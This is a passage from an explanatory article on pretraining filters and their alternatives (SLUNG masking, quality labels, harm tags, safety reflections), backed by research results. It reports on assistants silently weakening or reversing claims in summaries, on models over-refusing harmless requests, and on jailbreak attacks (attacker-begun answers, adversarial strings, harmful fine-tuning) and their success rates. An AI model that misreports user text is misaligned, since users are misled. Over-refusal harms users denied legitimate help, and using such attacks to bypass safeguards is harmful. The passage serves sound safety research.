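The danger should vary with the task. To quote a passage, the model can copy words already in the prompt. A translation needs offensive words that the prompt does not contain, so it depends more on what the model learned to write. Proofreading is mostly copying, except when the offensive word itself is misspelled. To correct a misspelled slur, the model has to produce the exact spelling on the blocklist, which a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data was never trained to produce. These are predictions from the theory, and they may be wrong for real assistants, which get much more training after pretraining.

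Assistants alter sensitive text without telling the user, but the best evidence traces this to post-training rather than pretraining filters. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which models would generally accept in one version and reject in the other. They asked 22 models, or versions of models, to summarise the documents. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

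Every model was less faithful to documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. The gap nearly vanished when the claim was a matter of opinion. In another test, seven models misreported 37–46% of 328 real posts containing health misinformation, mostly by weakening the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues then compared versions of the same model from different stages of post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO. On documents with unsafe or socially biased claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. One likely reason is that the preference data used in DPO sometimes marks a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse reply.

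Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety examples in its post-training data improved its faithfulness on the unsafe and biased documents by 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 after DPO. The overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2, because the model became slightly less faithful to documents with plain factual or mathematical errors. Safety data therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

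A pretraining filter could still contribute. Zahraei and colleagues did not compare models with different filters, and their documents contained false or prejudiced claims in the style of an official report, which a toxicity filter might well accept. They leave translation as an open question. One of their results suggests that pretraining is not the main cause. They measured how often OLMo 3, at each stage of training, assigned a higher probability to a faithful summary than to an unfaithful one. On the unsafe and biased documents, the base model did this more often than the finished assistant.

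To isolate the filter's effect, a researcher could take one model pretrained on filtered text and another pretrained on unfiltered text, give both the same translation training with no safety examples, and have bilingual raters compare the severity of threats before and after translation. The result would affect the remedy. New preference data can teach a model to favour an accurate translation over a polite one, but if a filter has also removed the offensive vocabulary, the developer would have to teach the model those words as well. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their DPO data so that the faithful summary was always the better reply, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. Telling the models to be faithful was less reliable and made five of the 15 models tested worse.

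## Can a model learn to read rejected text without learning to write it?

A small model can train on documents that a filter would reject and learn to recognise toxic text, without becoming as toxic as ordinary training would make it. To do this, the developer keeps the documents but changes what the model learns from them. The evidence comes from models with at most four billion parameters, and it concerns toxic or harmful text far more than misspelled prompts.

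A forum thread might contain an insult followed by a moderator's calm reply. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict the insult, and then to predict the reply with the insult as context. A filter that deletes the thread removes both lessons, although the developer only wanted to remove the first. The second is an example of how to respond to an insult, which an assistant needs when a user types one.

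### How SLUNG works

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* proposes a method called SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which aims to remove only the first lesson. A classifier scores short spans of each document, such as sentences. Every token xᵢ then gets a label lᵢ, which is 1 if its span is high-risk and 0 if not. In an insulting sentence, even the word "the" gets a 1. The model processes the whole document as usual, and training minimises

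L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) + lᵢ × f(xᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where p is the model's probability for the token. For acceptable tokens, this is the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens, the developer chooses a function f that doesn't reward the model for predicting them.

The masked version sets f to 0, which is ordinary loss masking. The network's representation of the insult then affects the loss only through how well the network predicts the moderator's reply.

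The unlikelihood version sets f to log(1 − p), which penalises the model for assigning probability to a high-risk token. The penalty is 0.01 when that probability is 1%, 0.22 at 20%, and 2.3 at 90%. It therefore falls mainly on high-risk tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, including ordinary words in sentences that the classifier has flagged by mistake.

### What an ideal learner would predict

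Masking changes the prediction problem that the formula for document filters described. An insult that no accepted document contains returns to the support as context, but only acceptable tokens count as continuations. A perfectly trained model would predict

p(token | prefix) × a(prefix, token) / a(prefix),

where p is now the probability in the raw corpus. Here a(prefix, token) is the chance that the token belongs to an acceptable span when it occurs at that point, and a(prefix) is the average of that chance over the next tokens in the raw corpus. This has the same form as the earlier formula, but a depends only on the current span, whereas h depends on the whole document.

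In the earlier example, an insult was followed by more abuse 70% of the time, by a sign that it was a quotation 10% of the time, and by a civil turn 20% of the time. If the classifier labels every sentence correctly, the masked model never continues with abuse, and it gives a sign of quotation a probability of 33% and a civil turn 67%. The strict document filter made those two equally likely because it accepted a larger share of the documents that quoted the insult than of those with a civil turn. Masking keeps the 1:2 ratio found in the unfiltered text, so it doesn't favor treating an insult as a quotation.

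The result still depends on the classifier. If it catches only 90% of the abusive sentences and flags nothing else, abuse makes up 19% of the masked model's continuations. A developer can lower that figure by flagging more sentences. This loses less with masking than with deletion, because the model can still use a wrongly flagged sentence as context. Rathi and Radford similarly found that even a poor classifier could filter well if they set its threshold to catch nearly all the target text and trained a larger model.

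A prompt that stops in the middle of a toxic sentence is harder. If its words already make the sentence high-risk, the classifier flags every possible next token until the sentence ends. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, as it did for blocklists, and the masked model's prediction depends on how the network generalises. Some of the toxic half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts probably test the model at points where masking left it untrained. The unlikelihood version trains the model there by lowering the probability of the toxic words. In a chat, the user's sentence usually ends before the assistant's reply begins, so the problem should matter less.

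### Toxic Reddit posts in OLMo's training text

The SLUNG experiment used OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, had been filtered for toxicity. The experimenters took a version saved shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the original documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text that had failed Dolma's filter, which made up 5% of the run.

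They scored each Reddit sentence with the classifier used for Dolma. Sentences scoring above 0.99, which they called definitely toxic, contained only 34 million tokens. Possibly toxic sentences contained another 81 million, and sentences scoring below 0.0001 contained 97 million, so nearly half of the rejected text was harmless according to the same classifier. The table shows how each model treated these sentences and its perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text.

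| Model | Non-toxic sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Trained | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Trained | Trained | Trained | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Trained | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Trained | Trained | Penalised | 17.91 |

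The experimenters measured toxic output by giving each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. They measured recognition by training a linear probe on the model's last layer to separate toxic from harmless online comments. They ran each training method three times with different Reddit documents.

Ordinary training on the Reddit text produced by far the most toxic output. The original OLMo was the least toxic but also the worst at recognising toxic text, and adding only the harmless Reddit sentences to its training didn't help. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic text better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less of it. This may be because a masked model doesn't have to predict the next word of an insult, so it can use more of its representation of the insult to capture the meaning.

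Instruction tuning on 150,000 examples improved recognition in every model, including the original OLMo. The two SLUNG models still had the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity. Before instruction tuning, perplexity on Dolma text was almost identical for all four newly trained models, at 10.82 or 10.83. The unlikelihood version did worse on harmless Reddit text, probably because its penalty also made it avoid the general style of Reddit. The experimenters had already stopped penalising possibly toxic sentences because the penalty slightly damaged the model.

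Shorter runs of a billion tokens used different amounts of toxic Reddit text, from 20 to 320 million tokens. Increasing the amount improved recognition with both ordinary training and masking. It also increased toxic output, though much less with masking. Missed sentences and the half-sentence prompts could each account for some of that increase.

The toxicity test may understate how often the models would produce toxic text in use, because it always picked the most probable next token and could miss toxic continuations that were slightly less likely
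. The recognition test shows that toxicity is easy to read from the network's internal state, but an assistant might not use that information when replying. The experimenters leave resistance to jailbreaks for future work. They also started from a nearly finished model, so the experiment can't show how masking would work throughout pretraining. In the medical experiments, masking from the start didn't improve refusals.

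### Learning about people without naming them

A second SLUNG experiment tested whether a model could learn facts about a person without learning to write the person's name. The experimenters fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short answers about fictitious authors, either as ordinary text or with SLUNG applied to the names. They then asked questions containing the names and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
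|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Penalised names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both versions of SLUNG preserved most of the gain in correct answers and nearly eliminated the names. The models wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject of the sentence. The masked model did this even though its training did not penalize it for writing a name.

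The earlier account of induction heads gave copying as a reason that toxic prompts produce toxic continuations, and this result suggests masking may reduce it. The untrained OLMo produced the names mostly by copying them from the questions, and masking largely stopped that. A masked model might also stop copying a user's insults. But a moderator who needs an exact quotation might not get one, because the model may avoid words even when they are in the prompt. The experiment did not test whether the model would repeat a name on request.

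### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Several other methods also keep rejected text in the corpus. Unlike masking, they let the model learn to write this text, and each relies on a different signal to stop the model from producing it.

| Method | What the model learns to do after bad text | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Masked SLUNG | Continue with acceptable text | 1 billion parameters |
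| "Good" and "bad" markers | Continue with acceptable text if a "good" marker comes next | 124 million |
| Harmfulness tags | Predict a warning tag | 1.7 billion |
| Safety reflections | Judge the text unsafe and stop | 4 billion |

Labelling text by quality is older than SLUNG. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the Detoxify classifier to score every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text. They put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored well and a "bad" marker before the others, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on all of it. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

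With no other prompt, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labelled training, a drop of about 13 times. The labelled model matched the ordinary model's accuracy on LAMBADA, while filtering and the other methods tested lowered it. The Detoxify classifier both labelled the training text and scored the output, so part of the improvement may be specific to Detoxify.

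For a prompt that contains an insult, a perfect labelled model would make the same prediction as a perfect masked one if the "good" marker comes just before the reply. Both would predict what follows the insult when the next sentence is acceptable. Putting the marker before the whole prompt instead labels the insult as good, which happens in the training text only when the classifier has made a mistake. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, the researchers blocked both markers during generation in the toxicity tests. The model therefore had to write later sentences without the markers that had come before every sentence in training.

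Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would produce toxic replies. The labelled model was up to ten times as resistant as the ordinary one, but its replies were still becoming more toxic after ten rounds. A model trained with an unlikelihood penalty was the most resistant to toxic prompts, including those from RealToxicityPrompts, but it did very badly on LAMBADA. This fits the argument that a penalty trains the model at points where masking doesn't, and it suggests that applying the penalty throughout pretraining would seriously harm the model's general performance.

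The main extra computation in labelling is running a classifier over the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues consider this small compared with pretraining, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model, and they cite later work that labelled only a fraction of the text. A mistaken "bad" label also does less damage than a mistaken deletion, since the model still trains on the sentence. However, the model also learns to write the bad text, and anyone with access to the weights can ask for it by putting the "bad" marker before a prompt.

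Labels can describe quality as well as toxicity. *Introspective X Training* (2026) sorted mathematical text into five quality levels and compared training on all of it, with labels, to training on only the best levels. When the model trained on only the top level, its performance began to fall after about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, apparently because it had run out of good text. For a fixed corpus, training on all the labelled text worked better. The label that worked best during testing was "medium-high", one step below the top, so a developer can't assume that asking for the highest quality gives the best answers.

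### Tags for harmful passages

Maini and colleagues used a special tag to mark only harmful text. They inserted it at random positions in each flagged passage, with tags making up about 5% of the length, so the model learns to expect the tag near harmful text. While the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. This makes generation take more computation.

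Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add the tagged passages, refusals and rewritten harmful pages. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Before that point, the training data contained only safe text. The model trained only on safe text produced the least safe completions before post-training. With ordinary generation, adding the material after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest base models, whereas SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the start. Adding the tags earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to separate inside the network.

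These results are further evidence that examples of harmful text and good responses to it can help. But Sam and colleagues didn't compare these models with one trained on raw text, so the results don't show that safe text alone is worse than no filtering. The models with earlier additions also trained on more synthetic text, but Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this text, which suggests that timing had its own effect.

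Tagging also depends on the classifier. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models often gave the highest harm ratings to pages that human reviewers considered completely safe, so they used a different model to rate the corpus. If many harmless pages were tagged, the tag would be a weaker warning, and SafeBeam would discard more harmless replies.

### Safety reflections

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, insert a short judgement into the pretraining text after every hundred words or so. A 600-million-parameter classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. They follow each unsafe verdict with the end-of-document token. A model trained on this text learns to check what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. In post-training, the model also learns to judge the user's prompt before replying.

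The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and attacked them in two ways. In the first, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and the model continues it. In the second, an automated search finds text that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. The table shows how often a judge model found that the answer complied with the harmful request.

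| Reflections used in | Answer begun by attacker | Added string, AdvBench | Added string, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Reflections in pretraining reduced compliance further, but only if post-training continued them. The model with reflections in both stages also recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Using reflections in both stages gave the lowest compliance in models ranging from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

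Li and colleagues used an artificial world of invented drugs to argue that deleting harmful text is not enough. They removed every training statement that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept statements that started from a drug and listed its harmful effects. When the attacker began the answer, the filtered model still named a harmful drug 31% of the time, so it had learned to reverse the remaining statements. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly stopped this but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. With reflections, the model complied 8% of the time and its accuracy was 75%. The model had only 135 million parameters, and every fact in its world followed a simple pattern, which may make such reversals easier than in real text.

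The protection weakens when someone else controls the training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the reflecting model complied with 7% of harmful requests if the developer mixed in some of the original post-training examples and prompted the model to begin with a reflection. Without those two measures, it complied with 79.5%. Reflections are therefore better suited to a company that offers fine-tuning through its own service than to one that publishes its weights.

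The extra computation includes running the classifier on every segment and having the model read and write the verdicts. When the attacker began the answer, a smaller model complied with 39% of requests if verdicts came every 300 words, and 21% if they came every 100 words. In Li and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised 91% of unsafe responses and 96% of safe ones, but it was much too strict with user prompts, accepting only 63% of the safe ones. If a model learned to be that strict, it might refuse many people who have legitimate reasons to discuss harmful text. It could stop halfway through translating the threat for the woman in the earlier example. She would at least notice this, whereas she could easily miss a softened translation.

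Li and colleagues report that a rival model, SafeLM, which is Maini and colleagues' finished model, refuses too often. It refused to write a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan and an advertisement for nappies. On 300 harmless requests, 89% of SafeLM's answers counted as helpful, compared with 94% for an ordinary model and 96% for the reflecting model. On a test of precise instruction-following, SafeLM scored 13%, less than half the score of either other model.

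It is unclear whether SafeLM's pretraining caused these refusals, because SafeLM also had different post-training from the models it was compared with and trained on six times as much text. Judges also preferred its answers more often on the same set of harmless requests. Sam and colleagues, who gave all their models the same post-training, found slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests when the safety material started earlier.

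### Training on messy prompts

Post-training offers a simpler way to keep bad text as context. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations, they masked the user's messages and trained only on the replies. This has the same effect as masked SLUNG, but it needs no classifier because the conversation format already shows which words the user wrote. If a message contains typos or abuse, the model learns how to reply to it without learning to write such messages. The replies stay clean even when the prompt is messy, which should also discourage the model from copying the user's style.

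Real prompts, such as those in WildChat, contain the mistakes people make, but the developer has to collect the prompts with permission and find a good reply to each, which is expensive for abusive or confusing messages. A cheaper option is to add typos to the prompts in an existing collection and keep the replies. Random letter swaps are easy to generate but don't cover texting abbreviations, dialect or lists of keywords, so a model might learn to cope with artificial typos and still misread real users. The changes must also preserve each prompt's meaning, since a typo in a drug's name or a number could make the original reply wrong.

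The SLUNG and reflection experiments provide only indirect evidence for this approach, because they tested toxic and harmful text. Instruction tuning improved recognition of toxic text even in the original OLMo, and adding reflections only in post-training prevented most harmful answers. Typo training may also need few examples, especially since many common misspellings survive pretraining filters. But Ye and colleagues found that light fine-tuning couldn't teach a model to correct its own math mistakes. Understanding a misspelled question is probably easier, but it could still be difficult if the filter has left very little informal writing.

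A direct test would start with the models proposed earlier, which differ only in their quality filter. It would post-train one copy of each on clean prompts and another on prompts with added typos, then measure accuracy on real misspelled questions. If typo training closed the gap between the two models, a developer could keep a strict filter and repair its effect on messy prompts in post-training. Repeating the test after further fine-tuning on clean text would show whether the repair lasts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly erased reflections that the model had learned only in post-training.
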